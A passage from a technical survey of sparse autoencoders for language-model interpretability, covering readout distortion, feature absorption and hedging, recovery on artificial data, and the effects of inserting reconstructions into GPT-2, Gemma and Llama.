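to $D^2_I$. The proof is short. The numbers $q_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X$, and a reconstruction of rank $r$ has a prediction operator of rank at most $r$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of that rank keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues and loses the rest. Keeping the top $r$ principal directions of the activations achieves exactly this.

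Here are three directions with invented sizes, again with $n\lambda = 1$:

| Direction | Cost in squared error | Cost in distortion | Cost in distortion if C counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Squared error gives A 25 times the weight of B, while distortion gives it only about one and a half times the weight, because the weight under distortion levels off near 1 once a direction is strong enough for a readout to use easily. Both criteria still rank directions in the same order, since $q_i$ always grows with $\sigma_i$, so with room for two directions both keep A and B.

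In this simplified problem, the same reconstruction minimises both squared error and the average readout error. A method that weights all readouts equally could not do better than PCA here.

The task prior in the last column gives 20 times the weight to labels that follow direction C, so leaving out C now adds more weighted distortion than leaving out B. This holds for any weight above 16 (0.64/0.04). The best pair for the weighted readouts is A and C, with a weighted distortion of 0.64 and a squared error of 4. The best pair for squared error is still A and B, with a squared error of 0.25 and a weighted distortion of 0.80. This is a proven trade-off, because no reconstruction with two directions reaches both minima.

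The ranking by weighted cost holds only if the prior and the activations share their principal patterns across tokens (formally, $\Sigma_y$ commutes with $XX^\top$). Otherwise, the best reconstruction may mix directions. A prior also does not protect labels that it omits.

The bigger difference is that the theorem assumes a limit on rank, while an SAE limits how many latents are active on each token. An SAE can use a different set of 32 latents on every token, and its 16,384 decoder columns can easily span all 768 dimensions, so its reconstructions need not have low rank. The theorem is more useful for diagnosis. If training for equally weighted readouts changes which directions an SAE preserves, as it did in Deshpande's tests on artificial data, the cause must be something left out of the rank problem, such as the choice of latents for each token or the overlap between features.

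### The combined objective

Deshpande turned readout distortion into a training loss and added it to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X\, Y \rVert_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$$

The first term is the normalised squared error. The second is relative readout distortion, estimated from a few lists of labels (the columns of $Y$). The third is any sparsity penalty the SAE's design requires. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance reconstruction against readouts.

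For an isotropic prior, the labels in $Y$ are random numbers, so the method needs no annotated text. At each training step, the program fits ridge readouts for these labels to the activations and, separately, to the reconstructions. It then adjusts the SAE to bring the two sets of predictions closer. Random labels work because the average of $\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,y \rVert^2$ over them equals $D^2_I$ if $\mathbb{E}[yy^\top] = I$. The estimate is reasonably precise. Deshpande's variance formula implies that with 16 random lists of labels, 128 tokens and a difference spread evenly over 32 directions, the standard deviation of the estimated numerator is about 5% of its true value. A researcher interested in a particular family of concepts can draw $Y$ from that family instead.

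Deshpande calls the result a decoder-preserving SAE. "Decoder" here means the refitted readout and not the SAE's own decoder.

### Readable but not usable

The objective could not do without its squared-error term, because readout distortion ignores rotations. Deshpande proves that

$$K_X = K_{\hat{X}} \iff X X^\top = \hat{X} \hat{X}^\top$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of activations. Distortion is therefore zero for all labels exactly when the reconstruction preserves every length and angle, that is, when $\hat{X} = XQ$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for their distance. They also showed that without a ridge penalty, the distance is also unchanged by many other transformations, including any invertible stretching or shearing.

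The penalty makes the difference because it depends on the size of the readout's weights, which changes when the readout undoes a stretch but not when it undoes a rotation. If a readout has weights $w$ on the original activations, the weights $Q^\top w$ have the same length and give the same predictions on the rotated activations.

Rotating the activations in the two-token example by 90 degrees preserves the predictions of a refitted readout but changes those of a frozen one. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For the labels (1, 0), the readout on the original activations has weights (0.5, 0) and predicts 0.5 and 0. Refitting it to the rotated activations gives weights (0, 0.5) and the same predictions, so the readout distortion is zero. If the old weights stay in place, as they would in a frozen network, the predictions become 0 and −0.5. The squared error between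 the original and rotated activations is twice that of outputting zeros.

Rotations with low reconstruction error can also make a frozen network respond wrongly. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ in a plane that contains the activations has an NMSE (squared error divided by squared size) of $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so an NMSE of 0.1 allows about 18 degrees. In the earlier example, the English word "cat" has an animal strength of 3 and a French strength of 0. After an 18-degree rotation towards the French axis, it has a French strength of 0.94, so a frozen neuron that fires when French strength exceeds 0.8 now fires on the English word. Omitting the French part of "chat" gives the same NMSE but removes information that a refitted readout could still recover after the rotation.

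A reconstruction can also be compatible with the frozen network but give poor readouts, if it loses only information that the later layers never use. Therefore, neither good readouts nor compatibility implies the other.

#### Errors in sensitive directions

Changes other than rotation can also disrupt a frozen network. The first-order formula $g \cdot \delta$ given earlier implies that a small error in a direction where the loss is steep can raise the loss more than a large error in a direction where it is flat.

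That formula is less informative about averages over a text, where gains and losses on different tokens can cancel. If the text follows the model's own probabilities, they cancel exactly to first order.

What remains is a second-order term, which output KL captures. For two equally likely tokens and a small shift $s$ in the logit difference, output KL is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{s^2}{8}$$

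which gives 0.02 for a shift of 0.4. The damage grows with the square of the sensitivity, so direction matters even more than the first-order formula suggests.

For example, suppose a unit step in one direction shifts the logit difference by 5, and a unit step in another shifts it by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the first direction shifts the logit difference by 0.5 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.031. An error of 2 in the second direction shifts it by 0.2 and gives a KL divergence of 0.005. The second squared error is 400 times the first, but the resulting KL divergence is about a sixth as large.

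These formulas hold only for small errors, but SAE errors are often not small. In the research log on Pythia, the norm of the error was more than half that of the activation. When errors are that large, the later layers can respond in ways that gradients at the original activation do not predict.

Sensitivity alone again shows only independence, but combined with the rank theorem it implies a trade-off between preserving readouts and staying compatible with the frozen network. For directions A, B and C from the table, suppose that all readouts are weighted equally, the reconstruction has room for two directions, and the later layers read A and C but ignore B. The lowest possible readout distortion is 0.04, and any reconstruction that reaches it loses the pattern that C carries across tokens. No rotation can recover that pattern, so a frozen layer that reads C must produce errors. Keeping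 A and C preserves everything the later layers use but raises readout distortion to 0.64. As before, the proof depends on the limit on rank, which an SAE does not have.

#### What a small squared error guarantees

Squared error still provides some protection. Deshpande proves that

$$D^2_I \le \left(\frac{\lVert X \rVert_{\mathrm{op}} + \lVert \hat{X} \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}}{n\lambda}\right)^2 \lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F^2$$

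where $\lVert X \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector. At a fixed penalty, and if the activations and reconstructions do not grow without limit, distortion must go to zero as the squared error does.

The bound can be very loose. In the example with one activation lengthened by 0.5, the bound on distortion is $2.5^2 \times 0.25 \approx 1.56$, but the actual distortion is 0.037. The bound is uninformative here because even a reconstruction of all zeros would have a distortion of only 0.5. If the activation is lengthened by 0.1 instead, the bound drops to 0.044 and the actual distortion to 0.002.

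The frozen network's layers compute continuous functions of the activation, so a small enough reconstruction error changes the output arbitrarily little, although the error may have to be very small in sensitive directions. A perfect reconstruction preserves all readouts and the model's output, so information preservation and frozen-network compatibility can conflict only when the reconstruction is imperfect. Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee sparse concentration, because the code can still be badly arranged.

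### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose "animal" applies to 100 tokens in a text and "elephant" to 30 of those. Each concept is represented by a direction in activation space. The two directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 when its concept is present. The obvious code has one latent for each concept. The animal latent fires 100 times and the elephant latent 30 times, for a total of 130 activations.

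The SAE can make the code sparser by adding the animal direction to the decoder column of the elephant latent, so that this latent reconstructs both "animal" and "elephant". The animal latent then doesn't need to fire on elephants. It fires on the other 70 tokens, the elephant latent fires on its 30, and the total falls to 100, with every reconstruction still perfect. But someone who uses the animal latent to detect animals will now miss every elephant, so its recall (the share of true cases it catches) falls from 100% to 70%. Inspecting the tokens it fires on won't reveal the problem, because they are all still animals.

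Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this failure its name and proved that it lowers the training loss. They write the two directions as $f_1$ (animal) and $f_2$ (elephant) and let a number $\delta$ run from 0, no absorption, to 1, full absorption. The encoder rows are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the decoder columns are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On an elephant token, the animal latent then has the value $1 - \delta$ and the elephant latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

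$$(1 - \delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which is $130 - 30\delta$ in the example. The more absorption there is, the lower the penalty, and the error stays at zero throughout.

The proof leaves out the usual rule that decoder columns have length 1. At full absorption, the elephant latent's column, $f_2 + f_1$, has length $\sqrt{2}$. With a column of length 1, the latent must fire at $\sqrt{2}$, and the total is $70 + 30\sqrt{2} \approx 112$ instead of 100. This is still less than 130, and the total still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion holds, although absorption lowers the total by less.

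The proof also compares SAEs only within one family and does not show that training would lead to the absorbed end of that family. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a small SAE on four artificial features, one of which occurred only when another did, and the SAE learned full absorption.

They then relaxed the assumptions. When the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was only partial. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but switched off when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. These values imply that the specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the general direction and the general latent made up any shortfall. In another test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A general latent in a real SAE may therefore fire only weakly on some tokens,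 and whether that counts as a miss depends on the threshold for calling it active.

### The lemma on per-token sparsity

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that absorption arises because the usual sparsity rules apply to each token separately. They claim in a lemma that, given equal reconstruction, both the L1 penalty and TopK strictly favour absorption. They also treat splitting, in which one concept is divided among several latents, as a form of the same problem.

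In their setup, a token has a strength $z_1$ along the general direction and $z_2$ along a perpendicular one, and a number $\alpha$ plays the part of $\delta$. Absorption changes the two latents' values from $z_1$ and $z_2$ to

$$(1 - \alpha)\,z_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

The sum of the new values is smaller because the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. With $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the values for each elephant token sum to $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2. This is the proof by Chanin and colleagues with columns of length 1.

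The lemma needs more assumptions than it states. The reconstruction stays equal only if the absorbing latent's direction contains the two parts in the ratio $\alpha z_1 : z_2$. A latent has a single direction for all tokens, so $z_2/z_1$ must be the same on every token where both parts occur. The lemma's formula for this direction also has $\alpha$ the wrong way round compared with the text beside it.

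Suppose the ratio of the two strengths varies between elephant tokens, and full absorption has given the elephant latent the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1. Reconstructing an elephant token at (1, 0.5) then takes the elephant latent for (0.5, 0.5) and the animal latent for the remaining (0.5, 0). The L1 penalty is 1.21 instead of 1.5, so it still favours absorption, but both latents are active and L0 is unchanged. A token at (1, 2) cannot be reconstructed exactly, because that would take two units of (1, 1) minus one unit of "animal", and latents cannot be negative. An SAE can reconstruct every elephant token exactly only if the ratio of "animal" to "elephant" in the elephant latent's direction is no larger than the smallest such ratio on any elephant token. This is one reason to expect partial absorption in practice.

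The claim about TopK is even weaker. TopK limits the number of active latents, not their size, and both latents are active for any $\alpha$ below 1. One becomes inactive only at exactly $\alpha = 1$, so TopK does not reward gradual movement towards absorption. Even then, L0 does not fall, because a TopK SAE uses a fixed number of latents. The SAE uses the freed place for another feature, which lowers its error.

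#### Whether absorption is a trade-off

At equal reconstruction, absorption does not reduce information preservation or frozen-network compatibility, because refitted readouts and the frozen network receive the same $\hat{x}$ whichever latents produced it. The proofs therefore show that concentration conflicts with sparsity for nested features within the family of SAEs they cover, but not that it conflicts with information preservation or compatibility.

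That conflict can also affect reconstruction when an SAE may use only a few latents per token. If an SAE has no learned offset and may use only one latent per token, it needs latents with different directions to rebuild the 70 other animals at (1, 0) and the 30 elephants at (1, 1) without error. A latent that fires on all 100 animals must use one direction for both groups. The best single direction leaves a squared error of 18.9 out of a total squared size of 130, or an NMSE of 0.145. No such SAE can therefore combine full recall in a single animal latent with perfect reconstruction. The trade-off disappears if the SAE may use two latents per token. An SAE with 32 active latents has the same kind of trade-off if its tokens contain more than 32 features worth encoding, but no theorem establishes whether they do.

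#### A penalty across tokens

The proposed remedy adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. For a pair of latents with similar decoder columns, Jin and colleagues take all the values of each latent in the batch, compute the length of that list (the square root of the sum of squares), and add the two lengths. They show that this penalty rises with $\alpha$, and so discourages absorption, if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

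Here $A$ is the sum of $z_1^2$ over tokens with only the general feature, and $B$ is the sum of $z_2^2$ over tokens with both. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 88.1% of 4,555 pairs that showed absorption met this condition.

Jin and colleagues' result is weaker than the conditional guarantee against splitting and absorption they describe. Below the threshold, the penalty falls as $\alpha$ rises, so its minimum is at the threshold and not at zero. In the elephant example, $A = 70$ and $B = 30$, which puts the threshold at 0.40. The penalty is 15.5 with no absorption, 14.9 at $\alpha = 0.40$ and 16.1 with full absorption. Minimizing the penalty alone would therefore avoid full absorption but still produce a moderate amount. The problem is milder when the general feature is much more common or stronger than the specific one. The median ratio $A/B$ in their measurements was about 82, which gives a threshold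 of 0.10, so for a typical pair the penalty alone would leave about a tenth of the absorption.

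## Experiments on artificial data with known features

The proofs so far describe what an SAE could learn, but training may produce a different result. This is hard to check in a real language model because nobody has a list of the model's features. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on artificial vectors built from features they chose, then compare the latents with those features.

To make one such vector, a program decides at random which features are present and how strongly, then adds up their directions:

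$$x = \sum_i b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. The results depend heavily on how many features share each dimension, how often each feature occurs, and whether features tend to occur together.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension, while earlier artificial tests had a ratio of about two. Each sample contained 20 features on average, and the features occurred independently. In one dataset, all features were equally common. In the other, their rates ranged from one sample in 16 to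 one in about 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real text. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the total number of features and the average number per sample.

A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

| Architecture | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, unequal rates |
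|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance with equal rates and 71% with unequal rates. The paper's best-known result is that BatchTopK with unequal rates explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. An early version of the paper presented this as a finding about SAEs in general, but a later version limits it to three of the four architectures.

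The 9% figure is less surprising given that it counts all features equally, whether they occur in one in 16 samples or one in 300,000. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If they were exactly the 297 most common, they made up about 60% of all feature occurrences. On the same assumption, the 43% of features that TopK recovered made up nearly 99%. More than a third of the features each occurred in fewer than one sample in 10,000 and together accounted for only 0.15% of occurrences, so learning them would barely reduce an SAE's squared error.

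BatchTopK found only 3 of 3,200 features when all features occurred at equal rates, so rarity can't explain that failure. The matching rule can't explain it either, since TopK passed the same test on the same data almost perfectly. Few matches at 0.8 are accidental, because in 100 dimensions the nearest of 3,200 random latents would typically have a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature. The most likely cause is training. Korznikov and colleagues guess that TopK's simpler rule is more stable on this kind of data. The result is still odd, because the number of features present varied between samples, and only BatchTopK can adjust its number of active latents to match.

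The data were also unusually hard. Even if each encoder row points exactly along its feature, an absent feature still gets a score through interference from the 20 that are present. In 100 dimensions, these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, while a feature that is present scores about 1. More than 50 of the 3,180 absent features would then score above 1, so the encoder could not reliably pick out the right 20. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation would be only 0.1, and practically no absent feature would score close to 1. Having more dimensions therefore makes the problem easier, whereas Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only be harder because real features are correlated. They may be right about the effect of correlation.

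Recovery in this sense also differs from sparse concentration because it depends only on the decoder columns, not on when latents fire. In the earlier example of full absorption, the animal latent never fired on elephants, but its column still pointed along "animal", so "animal" would count as recovered. The elephant latent fired on exactly the right tokens, but its column was an equal mix of "animal" and "elephant". Its cosine with "elephant" is therefore 0.71, so "elephant" would count as missed.

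### What recovery theorems cover

There are proofs that sparse features can be recovered under certain conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, list several, including a theorem that Donoho and Elad published in 2003. It depends on the coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If a code reconstructs a vector exactly and satisfies

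$$\lVert z \rVert_0 < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other code that is as sparse can reconstruct that vector. With a coherence of 0.1, the guarantee covers codes with up to five active features.

The theorem does not cover the data in *Sanity Checks*, where samples had about 20 active features. Any set of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.098, so the theorem can cover at most five active features. For random directions the coherence is around 0.5, and the guarantee covers only one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can still succeed when it is not met, as it did for TopK.

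The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Spielman and colleagues proved in 2012 that an efficient algorithm can learn a dictionary exactly, but only if the dictionary is complete, meaning that it has as many directions as dimensions and so no superposition. For larger dictionaries, Wu and Yu showed in 2018 that the true dictionary is locally identifiable when the number of active features is at most of order $1/\mu^2$. This is a weaker limit on sparsity, but local identifiability guarantees only that the true dictionary is a better solution than nearby dictionaries, and training that starts from random weights may never get near it.

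An SAE can also fail even if the codes are unique, because its encoder only multiplies by one matrix and applies a threshold, and finding the sparsest code may take a much longer computation. Korznikov and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But this result concerns worst cases, and TopK's success shows that a particular dataset can be much easier.

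### An L0 that does not match the data

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact reconstruction, which is usually impossible when an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than there are features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this case with perpendicular features, so that superposition could not cause any failure. They used five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, was positively correlated with each of the other four.

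An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Another SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractions). The latents for the four features other than $f_0$ each picked up some of $f_0$, but none of the other three features. When $f_0$ was negatively correlated with the others instead, these latents picked up a negative amount of it.

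A small example shows why. Feature B is present on 50 of 100 tokens. Feature A is present on 40 of those and 10 of the others, always at strength 1. The SAE has a latent for B but none available for A. Its learned offset can supply the average strength of A, 0.5, on every token, which leaves a total squared error of 25. If the SAE instead lowers the offset to 0.2 and adds 0.6 of A's direction to B's column, the reconstruction contains A at 0.8 when B is present and at 0.2 otherwise, and the error falls to 16. If the counts 40 and 10 are swapped, so that A mostly occurs without B, the best amount to add is −0.6. If A and B are independent, it is zero.

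This is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the idea for SAEs with too few latents in total, and found that hedging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. A low L0 has a similar effect, because a feature may have its own latent but that latent may not be among the few that are active. The reconstruction loss causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption, which also mixes features.

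Hedging lowers the error in the example without adding information. Both reconstructions vary only with whether B is present, so a refitted readout with an intercept and no ridge penalty predicts A equally well from either. A frozen network can still benefit. Suppose a neuron in a later layer should fire when A exceeds 0.7. Without hedging it never fires and misses all 50 tokens with A, while with hedging it is wrong on only 20 tokens. The drawback is that the latent is harder to interpret or use, because its direction now contains two features. If the encoder row tilts the same way, the latent can also start to fire on tokens that contain A without B.

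A larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11, although the firing rates they state add up to 9.9. At an L0 of 5, every latent of the trained SAE mixed features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the true features. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore favour the trained SAE over the correct one. The gap may overstate how much mixing features lowers the error, since the trained SAE could learn an offset and the hand-built one had none. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct SAE is not a local minimum of the squared error, because some small change towards mixed latents always lowers it.

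Reconstruction error trades off against correct features only while L0 is below the true value. At the true L0, the same SAE design learned the features exactly. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but less of it, and at an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct. SAEs learned the right features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but stayed partly wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11.

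In a language model the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, which should rise when latents share features. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rose sharply as L0 fell below roughly 200, and probes on a few latents did best at about the same L0. Many openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so hedging may be common in them.

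The cosine measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single right L0 for a whole SAE. At an L0 of 750, the projections of Gemma's activations onto the decoder columns suggested that some latents fired too often and others too rarely.

SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark of artificial data with more structured correlations, gives some evidence on both correlation and L0. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four architectures on it and measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, averaged over all features.

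| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that three of the architectures combine high explained variance with low recovery. However, the two measures also rise together in these experiments. They rank the architectures in the same order at $k = 20$, and every architecture does better on both at $k = 100$. High explained variance does not guarantee recovery, but I see no sign across these SAEs that improving one harms the other.

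### Training for readouts on artificial data

Deshpande used artificial data to test whether adding readout distortion to the training loss protects chosen readouts. The generator had more features than dimensions, and some weak features formed a protected subspace. In the simplified SAEs, the encoder and decoder shared one matrix and latents could be negative. The declared task prior made the training loss favour labels that depend on the protected features. The test used new samples and new combinations of the same features.

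Across ten seeds, median distortion on the protected tasks was 0.1755 for SAEs trained on squared error alone and 0.1332 for those with the task prior. The SAE with the prior did better in every seed. Deshpande reports a reduction of 25.3%, while the two medians give 24.1%. These figures may differ because the median of ten separate reductions need not equal the reduction in the median. Median NMSE fell from 0.0693 to 0.0667 with the prior. This improvement is not statistically clear, but there is no sign that the prior made reconstruction worse.

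Only part of the gain came from declaring the right tasks. In one control, Deshpande shuffled the rows of the task prior to break the link between labels and samples. The correct prior had 14.1% less distortion than this control. If that percentage applies to the medians, the shuffled prior had a distortion of about 0.155 and achieved nearly half of the total reduction. The rest seems specific to the declared tasks. The reduction stayed between 23.9% and 26.6% when the weight on the prior varied by a factor of 16. No threshold appeared at which the SAE started to prefer the protected directions, although the rank theorem gives reason to expect one.

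In a second experiment, Deshpande used an isotropic prior. Distortion again fell in all ten seeds, by a median of 15.5%, but this time median NMSE rose by 12.4%.

Deshpande does not say why only the isotropic prior increased squared error. One plausible reason is that the declared prior covers a limited set of weak features, so the SAE can improve those readouts with small changes that barely affect the total squared error, whereas the isotropic prior covers every direction and favours strong ones less than squared error does. Because the rank theorem does not apply to a sparse SAE, the SAE could then represent weak features better by giving up accuracy on strong ones, which would greatly increase squared error.

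In the first experiment, the SAE with the task prior had a squared error at least as low as the baseline's. Adding a term to the loss cannot improve an SAE that has already reached the lowest possible squared error, so the baseline either had room for improvement or was one of many SAEs with nearly the same error and quite different readouts. Protecting some readouts therefore need not worsen reconstruction in practice, though the best achievable SAEs may still face a trade-off.

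The 12.4% increase is also weak evidence for a general rule. Deshpande does not report varying the weight of the readout term in the isotropic experiment, and a smaller weight might have kept much of the gain with little or no increase.

### What artificial data leave out

All these experiments assume that activations are sums of sparse features with fixed directions. Real features may not fit that description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that language models arrange some concepts in a circle. A circle spans a plane, and an SAE might cover it with several latents that each respond to one arc. A decoder column would then have no single true direction to match, so the recovery scores used above would not apply. A feature present on nearly every token would break the sparsity assumption, making it less clear how many active latents an SAE should have.

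Experiments on artificial data also rarely include a downstream network. The vectors come from a formula, and no trained layers take them as input, so these experiments can compare latents, reconstructions and refitted readouts but cannot test compatibility with a frozen network. A researcher could add layers by hand, as in the hedging example with its one neuron, but the choice of layers would determine which errors matter.

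## Inserting reconstructions into an unchanged model

Testing compatibility with a frozen network requires a real language model. Gao and colleagues found in an experiment with GPT-4 that inserting an SAE can do a lot of damage. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of the damage comes from the size of the reconstruction error, how much from its direction, and how much from the layers that process it.

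### Errors of equal size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused an output KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up across tokens did not explain it either, because the gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The gap varied a lot between reconstructions, with many raising the KL about as much as a random point and many raising it far more.

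Random points are a lenient comparison because a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the later layers respond equally to 50 directions and ignore the rest. A random error puts about 6.5% of its squared length into those 50. An SAE error of the same length that puts 20% there causes about three times the KL, provided both errors are small enough that KL grows with the square of their length.

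Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore repeated the test with more realistic errors. For the direction of the error, they used either the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or the difference between two real activations. Both baselines generally gave a KL much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6 the gap nearly vanished for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the match varied considerably between layers, and they don't explain why.

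The new baseline makes SAE errors easier to explain, but inserting the reconstructions still harms the model as much as before. If an SAE error is about as harmful as a random mixture of what activations normally contain, then training has not kept errors out of the directions that later layers use. This is unsurprising, because the training loss has no term for effects on later layers.

Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors to different lengths. As the errors grew, the KL typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. A modest increase in a small error may therefore barely change the KL, while the same increase in a larger error raises it substantially.

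A related test suggests that GPT-2 treats reconstructions much like ordinary activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's response changed fastest. In one version, this was on average step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of real activations, and 52.5 for random targets. The small delay for reconstructions suggests that they lack some information that affects the model's response.

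#### The structure of the error

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) shows that SAE error is far from random. A linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

Uniform shrinkage and the loss of a whole direction both produce errors that are linear functions of the activation. A refitted readout can undo the shrinkage but cannot recover the lost direction, and a frozen network cannot adjust to either error.

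Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear half may consist partly of errors that the SAE introduces rather than features it has yet to learn. As evidence, they report that this half contains fewer unlearned features and that new SAEs trained on it do worse. If they are right, making SAEs larger should reduce this half less. But they found that after insertion it still accounts for a share of the extra loss proportional to its size.

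### A certificate for the original model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned insertion into a formal test. They ask whether one can prove an upper limit on the original model's loss using only a version of the model with an SAE inserted, plus a measurement of how far the two versions differ. They call the SAE version a proxy, and they call the limit a certificate. Their main inequality is

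$$R(M) \le R(h_{G^\star}) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

where $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss on new text, which they call its risk. The right-hand side has three parts:

- $R(h_{G^\star})$, the proxy risk, is the expected loss with the SAE inserted, when the SAE may use only a fixed pool of latents. The pool $G^\star$ contains every latent that was among the 64 largest on at least one token of a separate calibration text of 2.24 million tokens.
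- $\epsilon_{\mathrm{loss}}$, the loss gap, is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. Because it is absolute, gains on some sequences cannot cancel losses on others.
- $\eta$, the support mismatch, is the probability that a new input needs a latent from outside the pool. In that case the restricted and unrestricted SAEs may give different losses, and $\Delta$ is the most by which they can differ.

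The proof uses the triangle inequality. On any text, the original loss is at most the loss with the unrestricted SAE plus the absolute difference between the two losses. The restricted SAE gives the same output as the unrestricted one unless it lacks a needed latent, and such cases add at most $\Delta\eta$ on average.

$\Delta$ is finite only if no token's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average each predicted distribution with a uniform one, which gives $\Delta \approx 17$ bits for Llama-3-8B. Even a perfect prediction then has a loss of about 1 bit, so their losses are not comparable with losses computed without this averaging.

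The three quantities are estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate adds a margin for sampling error so that the whole bound holds with 95% confidence. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, tested on 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the proxy risk was 6.21 bits, the loss gap 0.92 and the mismatch term 0.05. Adding the margin of 0.75 gives a certificate of 7.92 bits, compared with a measured loss of 5.29 for the original model.

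#### What the certificate establishes

A certificate is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The study obtained non-vacuous certificates for SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, layer 12 of Gemma-2B and layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. Inserting the SAEs raised the loss by about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 bits respectively. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the SAEs and their positions also differed.

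The standard is lenient. When the proxy does worse on nearly every sequence, the loss gap is almost exactly the proxy risk minus the original loss, so the bound counts the damage twice:

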